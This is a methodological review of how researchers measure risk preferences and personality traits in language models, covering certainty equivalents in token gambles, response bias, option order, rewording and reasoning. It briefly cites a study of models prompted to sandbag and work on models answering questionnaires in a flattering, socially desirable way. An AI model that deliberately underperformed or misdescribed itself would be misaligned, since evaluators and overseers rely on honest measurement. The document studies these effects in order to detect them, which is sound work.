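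The formula can produce a number that the answers don't support. If a model chooses the gamble over a sure 15 tokens, the tester knows only that the model's certainty equivalent is above 15. If it accepts a sure 7 tokens but chooses the gamble over a sure 9, it has no single switching point, and the tester should report the inconsistency instead of an estimate.

To compare gambles in different units, Mikaelson and colleagues locate the certainty equivalent between the worst and best outcomes. Here that gives 7.5/20, or 0.375, where 0.5 is risk-neutral. Jia and colleagues instead assume that a payoff of x has a value of x raised to the power 1 − σ, and estimate σ, which is zero for a risk-neutral chooser. If the model also treats the probability of 0.5 at face value, then

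7.5^(1−σ) = 0.5 × 20^(1−σ),

and σ is about 0.29. This number should carry over to gambles of other sizes if the assumed curve is right. Mikaelson and colleagues decided against such a curve because earlier research had not found one that fits models in general.

Neither method separates a model's dislike of risk from how much it values the tokens. A model that treated every token after the tenth as nearly useless would also look risk-averse.

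### Near-empty prompts and hotel bookings

Unlike the gamble, Kwon and Zou's prompts specify no options. They wrote 36 openers in six styles, from phrases such as "This article presents," to bare punctuation, and left out names and subject words. The models continued each opener for up to 4,096 tokens, and another model labelled the topic of each text.

Models gave more varied answers when Kwon and Zou dropped the chat template. When models were asked for a metaphor about time in the usual chat format, most answers involved a river or a weaver. Without the template, models also produced metaphors about mirrors, architects and currency. The topic results held when Kwon and Zou split the openers at random within each style, but they changed with the style. Openers that sounded like an article led to more text about medicine and biology.

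This design is good for discovering differences that nobody thought to ask about, but it has several weaknesses as a measurement. How often a model writes about a topic doesn't show that it would choose that topic over an alternative, and is weak evidence of ability. The GPT-OSS models wrote about law in under 0.2% of cases, yet do not necessarily perform worse on legal tests. Free text also needs a judge, and three labelling models all agreed on only 63% of a sample. About 7% of the outputs broke down into repeated phrases. People almost never use an assistant without its chat template, so the design avoids the prompt's influence but is less realistic.

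*PriceBench* draws on 179 real New York hotels, with ten attributes each, and changes six of them, including price and review score, every time a hotel appears. Each of 29 models made 1,800 choices between two hotels, and all but one also made 1,800 choices among three. The models then repeated every choice with the hotels in a different order. One question offers a three-star hotel at $148 a night with a review score of 8.0, or a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, while Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one.

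A single booking reveals little because the hotels differ in many ways at once. *PriceBench* therefore fits a statistical model that estimates the weight of each attribute with the others held constant. The weight on the logarithm of price was −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. Doubling a hotel's price therefore divides the odds that GPT-5.4 will choose it by about 130, but cuts the odds for the Qwen model by only about a quarter. These figures exclude five models that chose almost entirely by position and one that gave no usable answers.

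The method measures several preferences at once, without asking about any of them, in a task people actually give to models, but it offers researchers less control. The hotels are real, so their reputations can affect the choice, and an apparent preference for the Wyndham chain is based on only five properties. A low price can also suggest poor quality, which may be why several models slightly preferred rooms priced a little above the cheapest group. Each weight reflects both how strong a preference is and how consistently the model applies it, so it is safer to compare models by the ratio of two weights, such as review score to price, than by either weight alone.

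The hotel task is only partly realistic. The models answered in at most 16 tokens and could not search or consult a user, while a working booking agent might compare dozens of hotels and reason about each. The task also has no neutral point. In the gamble, 10 tokens marks the line between risk aversion and risk seeking, but no level of price sensitivity counts as neutral, so *PriceBench* can show only that one model is more sensitive to price than another.

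## Separating a tendency from a response habit

Five of the 29 models in the hotel benchmark chose almost entirely by position, a habit that is easy to distinguish from a preference for certain hotels. A weaker habit is harder to notice because it mixes with whatever preference the model has. A model that favors high numbers will look anxious when it rates statements about worrying and outgoing when it rates statements about parties. Similarly, a model that favors option B will look willing to take risks if the tester always puts the gamble under B.

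Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that three models agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. They scored every answer so that a higher number meant more of the trait, then subtracted the average for the reverse-keyed items from the average for the rest. A program that fully agreed with everything would score 4, and a consistent respondent about zero. The average over roughly a million people was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of those people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5.

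### The measurement model

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum of parts:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

- x is the answer to one item.
- m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- θ (theta) is the trait, on the same scale as the answers.
- k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which a high answer indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item.
- b is the response bias. A positive b raises every answer and a negative b lowers every answer, whatever the item is about.
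- The error is whatever else affects that one answer.

The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Over many items the errors roughly cancel, which leaves

forward mean = θ + b
reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding the two lines removes the trait. Rearranging gives an estimate of each:

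θ = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2
b = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.2, so the trait estimate is 3.2, barely above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4.0, so the bias is 1.0 toward the high end of the scale. A tester who used only the forward items would have reported a neuroticism score of 4.2. Using only the reverse items would have made the same model look calm, with a score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

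The formula assumes that the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item. It also ignores the ends of the scale, which matters for heavily biased models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the size of the bias and the distance of the trait estimate from 3 can't add up to more than 2. A model that answers 5 to everything has a bias of 2, so the limits of the scale alone force its trait estimate to be 3.

### The same calculation for choices

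In a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, the label does the work of the keying. Suppose a model takes option B 80% of the time when B is the gamble, and 70% of the time when A is the gamble. It therefore gambles in 80% of the first set of runs and only 30% of the second, and the average is 55%. The formulas give the same answer with a midpoint of 50%:

risky rate = 50% + (80% − 70%) / 2 = 55%
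pull toward B = (80% + 70%) / 2 − 50% = 25 percentage points

A tester who always labelled the gamble B would have reported that the model favours risk. Even the 55% figure doesn't establish that, because with 50 runs of each version its standard error is about 4 points.

The two versions have to be paired by what the answers mean, which is easy to get wrong. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) put questions about legal texts to five models and concluded that in English they lean toward "no", whether that signals agreement or disagreement. The baseline was how often each model chose the second option when the question was neutral. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this sentence is a definition?" means that the sentence is a definition, which is the first option, so that answer should be compared with how often the model chose the first option.

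Pairing the same counts by meaning suggests a lean toward "yes" instead. If a model had no habit of favoring either answer, its shares of "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions would add up to 100%. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, the shares were 75% and 53%, a total of 128%, so it leaned toward "yes". The total was at least 120% for three of the other models and 98% for GPT-4o. Trouble with double negatives may explain some of the excess, but these counts are poor evidence of a general lean toward "no".

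The order of the options can also shift a certainty equivalent. When Mikaelson and colleagues swapped the gamble and the sure amount, the switching point did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but it moved by 0.95 tokens for Claude Opus 5. When Claude Opus 5 gambled for tokens of its own, its certainty equivalent was only 0.40 tokens below the 9.50 that five other models shared. A tester who used only one order could have badly overstated that difference or missed it.

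### Bias and trait in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied the formula to 56 post-trained models, 46 with downloadable weights and 10 proprietary. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the 300-item questionnaire, which 20,993 people had answered. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk and came from a battery that 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory. In the main condition, they presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0 and required the model to give one of the permitted answers.

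The study's main test is the correlation between forward and reverse means across respondents. It will be negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and positive if they differ mostly in bias, because both means will rise together. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Across all five traits, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. When the five models that gave the same answer to every item were excluded, the correlations for models were lower but still between +0.55 and +0.74.

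When trait and bias are independent, the correlation ρ converts directly into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. For neuroticism, it accounted for 84% in models and 9% in people.

Response habits change how to read Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of a scale's quality. Alpha rises toward 1 as the items of a scale agree more closely, and researchers usually take a high value as a sign that the items measure one thing. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models reached alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, agreement between items fell to about zero and alpha turned negative, down to −0.52 on one behavioural task. A strong response habit should produce a negative alpha on a balanced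 instrument, because once the tester flips the reverse-keyed answers, the habit raises some item scores and lowers others.

Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The pattern held under ten ways of prompting the models and reading their answers, and in smaller and larger models. Meyer and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because models had trouble with the word "not", which many reverse-keyed items contain. Dropping the items with "not" left the correlations between forward and reverse means almost unchanged.

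Because of the same bias, a tester can create an artificial profile by choosing which items to include. Meyer and colleagues scored every model twice on the instruments that allowed it, once using only the forward items and once using only the reverse items. On their index of average bias, which determines how far apart the two profiles are, the average person scored 0.09, proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open models averaged 0.48. The bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality instruments (0.30).

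Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioural tasks do not avoid the problem. Their reasoning is sound, since a label can mislead in a gamble as easily as in a questionnaire, but only three of the 24 risk instruments in their main analysis are behavioural tasks. In one of the three, the position of the risky option changed together with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that treats losses differently from gains would appear to favour a position. Many gambles that differ only in label and order would provide better evidence.

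### How far the result reaches

Most of the panel were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and half of the open models had 7.5 billion or fewer. Within that range, size was at most weakly related to the strength of the bias, with correlations no stronger than −0.25. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's for openness and extraversion. But ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and they answered the risk instruments with reasoning switched off. The prompts also told every model to act as a respondent, which is a minimal role.

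More recent evidence suggests that frontier models still have response habits, though in different forms. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, for 1.35 million trials. Every configuration showed at least one response habit. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 toward "no". Varying the wording and the order of the options independently separated this into 0.70 for the word itself and 0.21 for its position as the last option. Reasoning removed most of this model's bias, but in other models it reduced one habit and left another intact, so testers cannot rely on reasoning to remove response habits.

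A high bias share also doesn't show whether each model has a tendency, because the share describes only differences between models. If all 56 models were equally calm, the trait would explain none of the differences, and even a tiny bias would explain all of them. The gambles for tokens are close to a real example. Several recent models switch at the same risk-neutral point regardless of order, so they have a definite way of choosing even though it does not distinguish them.

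Post-training could produce such shared tendencies by shifting nearly all assistants in the same direction, which would leave them with similar scores. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. They also found that post-trained models had shifted toward socially desirable traits relative to their base models.

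In the panel of 56, however, most trait estimates lay near the midpoint, so those data show little sign of a strong shared trait. They are not good evidence against one either, because the scale left little room for it to show in the models with the largest biases.

Models can still differ after response bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral a word is. They split each rating into a part shared by all the models, the model's general tendency to give high or low numbers, a part specific to that model and word, and noise. The part specific to model and word accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34% for its association with a gender. A model's departures from the consensus on one scale were also easier to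 predict from its own departures on other scales than from those of other models. This is good evidence that models differ in more than response habits, but rating particular words unusually is very different from being consistently cautious in risky choices.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire written for language models, with items about conduct such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. About half of the direct items are reverse-keyed. The five resulting scales had alphas of at least 0.93, but this may not be the consistency that the balanced human questionnaires lacked. Contreras chose each item's scoring direction from its statistical relationship to the other items, so a reverse-keyed item that followed the response habit could have been scored as a forward-keyed one. Separate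 means for the two kinds of item would show whether this happened.

### Distortions that balancing leaves in place

Reverse-keyed items do not detect a model that describes itself flatteringly. Such a model agrees that it keeps its cool and denies that it worries, as a calm model would, so the scoring formula counts the flattery as part of the trait. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) addressed this by pairing statements about different traits that sound equally good and asking which is more accurate. They then told nine models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. Scores under the two instructions differed substantially less with the pairs than with ordinary rating scales. All of these runs used invented personas, so they show that the format resists faking when a model plays a character, but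 not what it would measure in the default condition.

A model's lean toward the affirmative answer can also depend on how the answers are labeled. Huang found that GPT-5.6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, showed almost no lean when yes/no questions were asked in both directions. When A and B replaced yes and no, the model had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative answer, whichever letter or position carried it. In a gamble, a tester can avoid this by describing both options and asking which one the model takes, because neither choice then affirms or rejects a proposal.

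### Balancing a task

Swapping the contents of A and B is not enough to identify a habit, because the gamble is still listed second whenever it is labelled B. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a study of models instructed to underperform, had this problem and could not distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list. Separating the two takes four versions of the gamble, in which it is labelled A or B and listed first or second.

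| Version | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: sure amount | B: gamble |
| 2 | A: gamble | B: sure amount |
| 3 | B: sure amount | A: gamble |
| 4 | B: gamble | A: sure amount |

The model in the earlier example gambled 80% of the time in version 1 and 30% in version 2. If it favors the letter B, it will gamble about 80% of the time in version 4 and 30% in version 3. If it favors the second position, those figures will be reversed. The average over all four versions is 55% in both cases, so the tester can estimate the tendency without knowing which habit the model has.

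For the gamble over 20 tokens, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Describe both options neutrally and ask which one the model takes.
2. Run each version equally often at every sure amount. Fifty runs do not divide by four, so use 52, with 13 of each version.
3. Find the switching point separately for each version, then average the four. Pooling the runs first can mislead: a model that switches sharply at 7 tokens in one order and at 9 in the other would look like a single hesitant chooser.
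4. Report the size of the habit beside the tendency. A model that always answers B gambles in exactly half of the runs, and the tester should record that as a failed measurement, not as risk neutrality.
5. Repeat part of the task with other labels, such as 1 and 2. In most of the 13 small open models that Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested for *The Unsampled Truth*, changing the answer symbols or the task instruction shifted the answers more than rephrasing the questionnaire item did.
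6. Let the model state its choice in its own words in some runs, without any labels, and have a second model record the choice. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy for hosted models that return just text. But free answers worked well for Huang, whose two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.
7. For a questionnaire, use as many reverse-keyed items as forward ones. If no reverse-keyed items exist, reversing the answer scale on half of the items might serve instead. Meyer and colleagues propose this but have not tested it, and they found that reversing the scale on every item does not help.
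8. Before claiming that one model is bolder than another, rank the models using only the runs in which the gamble is B, and again using only those in which it is A. If the order changes by more than chance would explain, the labels are responsible for at least part of the ranking.

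## Repeating and rewording the task

Balancing labels and positions removes one way a prompt can create a false tendency. The result may still depend on the tester's exact wording, and running the same prompt hundreds of times won't show whether it does.

A released model's parameters do not change between runs. If the tester clears the conversation and sends the same text, the model assigns the same probabilities to the same tokens, and only the random draws differ. Suppose the model chooses the gamble with probability 0.30 under one wording. The share of gambles will usually fall within 13 percentage points of 30% in 50 runs, and within 1.3 points in 5,000 runs. More runs make the estimate for that wording more precise, but they cannot show whether another wording would give a different probability, such as 0.60.

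Repeating a task is weaker evidence of a lasting tendency in a model than in a person. If someone fills in a questionnaire twice, a month apart, their mood and company will have varied in between, so agreement between the two scores is evidence of something lasting. Clearing a model's conversation between runs leaves no such variation to test its answers against. At temperature 0 its answers will agree almost perfectly whatever they are, so "100% agreement over 100 runs" is mostly a result of the temperature setting. Repeating the task at a later date has some value with a hosted model, because the company may have changed the model or its hidden instructions.

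Mikaelson and colleagues calculate sampling stability from the share of sure choices at each of the eleven amounts. They simulate new sets of 50 answers from those shares and refit the curve 2,000 times to see how much the certainty equivalent varies. This requires no further answers from the model, because the probabilities already determine how much repeated runs will differ. Sampling stability is still useful as a measure of how sharply a model switches.

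### Spending the runs on wordings

Suppose a tester writes k wordings of a task and runs each one n times. If the wordings are a fair sample of equivalent ones, the variance of the average result is

(variance between wordings) / k + (variance of a single run) / (k × n).

Suppose a model gambles about half the time, and its true rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Running one wording 500 times gives a standard error of about 10.2 points, while running fifty wordings ten times each gives 2.6 points with the same number of runs. A tester who uses only one wording cannot detect the larger error, because the standard error calculated from those 500 answers alone is only 2.2 points.

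The formula is too optimistic if the wordings resemble one another. Fifty paraphrases by the same writer or language model may share vocabulary and tone, in which case consistent answers across them are weak evidence of how the tested model would respond to someone else's phrasing.

### Questionnaires under rewording

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire to 23 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They shuffled the items into 250 random orders. Separately, they used 100 paraphrases of each item, which a Qwen3 model wrote and two of the researchers checked. They set the temperature to 0, so differences between runs came almost entirely from changes to the text.

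The answers still varied. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 to an item in nine runs out of ten, and 5 in the tenth, has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five score on this questionnaire averages eight to ten items, so if the items varied independently, the score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Variation of that size is weak evidence for Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior. The lower variation in larger models is also weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because their scores were more extreme and an answer near the end of a scale has less room to vary.

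Item order can matter only if the model sees its earlier answers, and the shuffled runs kept the whole questionnaire in one conversation. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids this source of instability. Keeping all the items in one conversation greatly increased the spread in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones. The reduction doesn't necessarily show that the larger models have more stable tendencies, since a capable model can match its answer about being quiet to its earlier answer about being talkative.

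The effects of wording are harder to remove. In the four larger models, paraphrasing the items produced more spread than shuffling alone, while in the smaller ones it made no significant difference. Only four models showed this effect, but they are the ones most like the assistants people use. Rewriting the items to suit a language model better, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the spread about the same.

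The role-play results suggest that consistent answers are not a reliable sign of a model's default. Prompts that made the model a Buddhist monk or a teacher produced less variable answers than the assistant baseline did, so a tester who picked the prompt with the most consistent answers would have chosen an assigned role over the default condition. A clinical profile of schizophrenia made the answers more variable. Tosato and colleagues generalize from this to "misaligned personas", but their antisocial profile had no significant effect on variability, so one case supports the generalization and one counts against it.

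### Changing the language

Translating a questionnaire is a more severe test than paraphrasing it. Suppose one model's openness score falls from 4.7 in English to 4.0 in Chinese, while another model's score rises. If both scores had fallen by 0.7, the gap between the models would be the same in both languages. Because the scores move in opposite directions, the size of the gap depends on the language of the questionnaire, and the order of the models could too.

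Changing the prompt language can also shift different models in the same direction. Çelebi (2025) reports in *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts* that Jackson Lu and Lu Doris Zhang found that OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE emphasized autonomy when prompted in English and social harmony when prompted in Chinese. Because both companies' models shifted the same way, the difference probably comes more from what people write in each language than from either model.

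Whether a translated task is still the same task is debatable. A Chinese word for "imaginative" may carry associations that the English word lacks, and a model's habit of choosing high numbers may also differ between languages. A tester can reasonably claim a tendency for English prompts only, but should state that limit and not extend the claim to users who write in Chinese.

### Gambles under rewording

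The best evidence of stability comes from the gamble over 20 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four frontier models on two large sets of rewordings. The first set rewrites the prompt, for example by putting the options in a table or by adopting the tone of a contract, a drill sergeant or a detective story. They count 37 such variants, though their appendix lists only 31. The second set consists of the original prompt and 30 versions that each add one sentence. Some additions are irrelevant, such as "It is a Tuesday." Others might sway a model without a firm preference, such as a statement that most people take the certain amount.

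The table gives the spread of the results in tokens, rounded to two decimals. A larger spread means a less stable model. The row for repeated runs shows a standard deviation, and the other rows show the difference between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.31 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
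| Rewritten prompt | 0.86 | 0 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.91 | 0 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separately | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 |

In Mikaelson and colleagues' table, Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in every row. They mistakenly describe it as "substantially more stable than the other models", but later in the paper they call the other three near-perfectly stable, which fits the numbers.

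The figures for Opus also show how little a tester can learn by repeating the same prompt. The figure for repeated runs is scaled to a single pass through the eleven amounts. With 50 passes, the standard error is about 0.04 tokens, which would seem to fix the certainty equivalent to within a tenth of a token, but rewriting the prompt moves it by nearly a whole token.

For the two rows on wording, Mikaelson and colleagues left out the most variable fifth of the variants. A zero in those rows therefore means that about four-fifths of the wordings gave the same result, while the rest could have changed it by any amount. Leaving out extreme cases makes sense when they are likely to be mistakes, but they are the cases readers most want to see in a test of whether wording matters.

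A few variants also change more than the wording. Two of the rewritten prompts give the model the goal of maximizing its tokens, which is close to an instruction to choose the higher average. Adding a similar goal to some of the realistic scenarios, including one about farm policy, caused most of the instability the experimenters found there. A tester should decide in advance which rewordings leave the task unchanged and report the doubtful ones separately.

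To study the longer historical trend, Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, in three sizes. Newer models were generally more stable than older ones, and larger models more stable than smaller ones. But the tests on these fifteen models varied only answer format, option order, presentation and reasoning. They did not include the rewritten prompts or the added sentences, so the trend is weaker evidence about wording than it first appears.

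### Why 9.5 counts as neutral

The newer models also moved toward risk neutrality. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29, and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues call 9.49 perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10. This is justified because the task uses one-token steps, so a risk-neutral model that chooses certainty in the tie at 10 scores 9.5. The 95% interval around a score of 9.50 runs from 9.02 to 9.98, nearly the whole step from 9 to 10.

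By the same reasoning, a model that splits its answers evenly at 10 scores about 10. Mikaelson and colleagues label GPT-4.1 mini risk-seeking, but its score of 10.02 looks neutral.

A finer scale can separate a tie-break from a slight dislike of risk. If the gamble pays 200 tokens or nothing and the sure amounts still rise by one, a model that only breaks ties toward certainty should score 99.5, while one that gives up 5% of the average payoff to avoid risk should score about 95. The dollar gambles in the same benchmark used steps of 2.5% of the average payoff instead of 10%, and GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral in them at the lowest stakes. That favors the tie-break explanation, although the dollar prompt also differed in other ways.

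### Why reasoning helps in one task and hurts in another

Models' questionnaire answers drift, but their choices between gambles hardly change. These findings seem to conflict, and Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offer a way to reconcile them. They gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between risky options, and varied the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the chooser had to explain the decision. They compared each set of choices with always picking the option with the higher average payoff.

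The models fell into two groups. Leading reasoning models, trained to work through problems before answering, made choices that correlated with the imaginary chooser's at 0.86 to 1 and barely changed with order or framing. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5, and order and framing both had large effects. Neither group's choices closely resembled the people's.

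Training seems to matter more here than size. The ordinary assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B belongs with the conversational models, while a version of the same size trained for mathematics belongs with the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues found similar splits in other open families. However, the paired versions differ in more than mathematical training. The experiment also used only three basic pairs of options, so the exact correlations may not carry over to other gambles.

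In the questionnaires, reasoning had the opposite effect. Tosato and colleagues found that GPT-OSS models gave more variable answers as their reasoning effort rose, and that reasoning versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more than their non-reasoning counterparts. They ran this comparison at temperature 0.6, so sampling noise contributes to the spread. The contrast with gambles still makes sense, because different chains of reasoning about a gamble can arrive at the same number. Rating an item such as "Is talkative" involves no calculation, so one chain may rely on the length of the model's replies and another on the fact that it never starts a conversation, which leads to different ratings.

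On this account, the evidence is mixed at least as much because of the tasks as because of the models. This is still an inference, because the two studies used different models as well as different tasks. A direct test would give the same current models both a reworded questionnaire and a reworded gamble, with reasoning on and off.

### Does calculation explain the stability?

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models are stable because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the larger one. This would explain both their stability and their risk neutrality, since the calculation gives the same answer however someone phrases the question.

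Several results fit this. The older OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all eleven sure amounts at once and when they were prompted to reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. Ge and colleagues made it harder by replacing the stated odds with a record of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The leading reasoning models moved only moderately away from the option with the higher average payoff, but conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved a long way.

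In Ge and colleagues' tests, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the higher average, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. If the difficulty of the sums were the only cause, showing the work should have helped more. Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models, which lack training in mathematical reasoning, may just write more when asked for mathematics.

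Older models could do the arithmetic, contrary to the simplest version of the proposal. Mikaelson and colleagues examined 13,538 replies in which older and newer models from seven families chose the option with the lower average. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the value was rarely wrong. The older models more often worked out the average and then chose against it because of the scenario. Newer models tend to choose according to the average. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice, but the change in choices between older and newer models is consistent with those reasons.

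Rules other than expected value can also produce stability. In three scenarios where the low outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models stayed cautious, well away from the higher average. Rewording moved them by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best outcomes. In three others, where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved them by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a model is stable when the situation leaves it one obvious rule to follow. That seems a better explanation than expected value alone, though six cases are too few to establish it.

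A model that answers consistently on the token gamble may still depart from expected value when the stakes are larger. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the steadiest model in the rewording test, went from giving up about 5% to 15%. Two less capable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. The sensitivity to stakes may come from human attitudes in the training data or from caution learned in post-training, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

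### Whether a shared calculation belongs to a model

A model that consistently picks the option with the higher average payoff has a tendency in the ordinary sense, because it could have chosen differently, as its predecessors often did. The result is a good guide to how GPT-5.6 Sol will treat a small gamble, but it also holds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it does not describe anything particular to either model.

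A simple ratio shows the difficulty. When a tester gives several models the same set of wordings, the share of the variation that reflects differences between models is

(variance between models) / (variance between models + variance between wordings).

If the models' certainty equivalents have a standard deviation of 0.5 tokens and rewording adds one of 0.3, differences between models account for 0.25/0.34, or 74%, of the total variance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both score 9.50, so the variance between them is zero, and the tester cannot tell them apart even though their scores hardly change with wording. They may still differ somewhere between 9 and 10, but the one-token steps are too coarse to show it.

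Claude Opus 5 is one of the few recent models with a distinctive score. But when it gambles for its own tokens, rewording the prompt changes its score by 0.86, more than twice the score's distance from the common 9.50. The gap is larger when the tokens go to a person, with Opus scoring 7.98 and GPT-5.6 Sol still scoring 9.50. That difference of 1.52 would probably remain after rewording, but the rewording test covered only the version in which the model plays for itself.

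The profiles that Mikaelson and colleagues built from 21 settings suggest where models might differ. Eight settings use tokens, and thirteen are scenarios on subjects ranging from medicine and farming to an AI's own computing power. Each model's baseline is its response to bare gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from their baselines only in the pension-fund scenario, and Claude Sonnet 5 did not depart from its baseline in any setting. Older models from the same four families departed from theirs in 5 to 13 settings.

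Opus behaved much as its baseline predicted in all eight token settings, but was more cautious than predicted in nine of the thirteen scenarios. The largest shift, 0.44 of the distance between the worst and best outcomes, came in the scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review. In one reply, Opus chose a sure 14 decisions in 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10. It wrote that the gamble had the higher average but that independence was not something to maximize. In a sample reply to the same scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the gamble's average as 45 and chose it over a sure 34.

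This looks more like a tendency of one particular model than a score of 9.50 does, because both models did the same calculation and only one acted on it. But it may be a tendency to defer to human oversight rather than a dislike of risk. The prompt describes the model as an AI system under a governance framework, so the model has more than numbers to respond to. Wording is most likely to matter in scenarios like this, where a model has to weigh a calculation against other considerations.

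To compare models on such tasks, the tester should give them all the same wordings and calculate the difference between models separately for each one. Suppose four wordings give one model certainty equivalents of 7.4, 8.0, 8.4 and 8.6 tokens, and give another 8.5, 9.0, 9.3 and 9.5. The first model is more cautious under every wording, by 0.9 to 1.1 tokens, so the tester can report that it is the more cautious of the two even though wording shifts both models' results. Comparing only the ranges could hide this difference because they overlap. If the models' order changed with the wording, the tester could call one model more cautious only for the wordings where it was.

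## Comparing the same model across tasks and opponents

A model may turn down gambles for tokens under every wording and still put a client's savings into volatile shares. To call it cautious in general, a tester needs evidence of rank-order stability, meaning that models ranked by caution keep the same order across tasks. Raw scores are poor evidence of general caution because tasks use different scales and every model might take more risks with tokens than with patients' health.

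### A precise score from one kind of choice

Buchanan and Foster show how much a tester can learn without leaving a single domain. They assume that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

and they estimate β from its choices. A model with a β of zero cares only about the expected return, and a larger β means more risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

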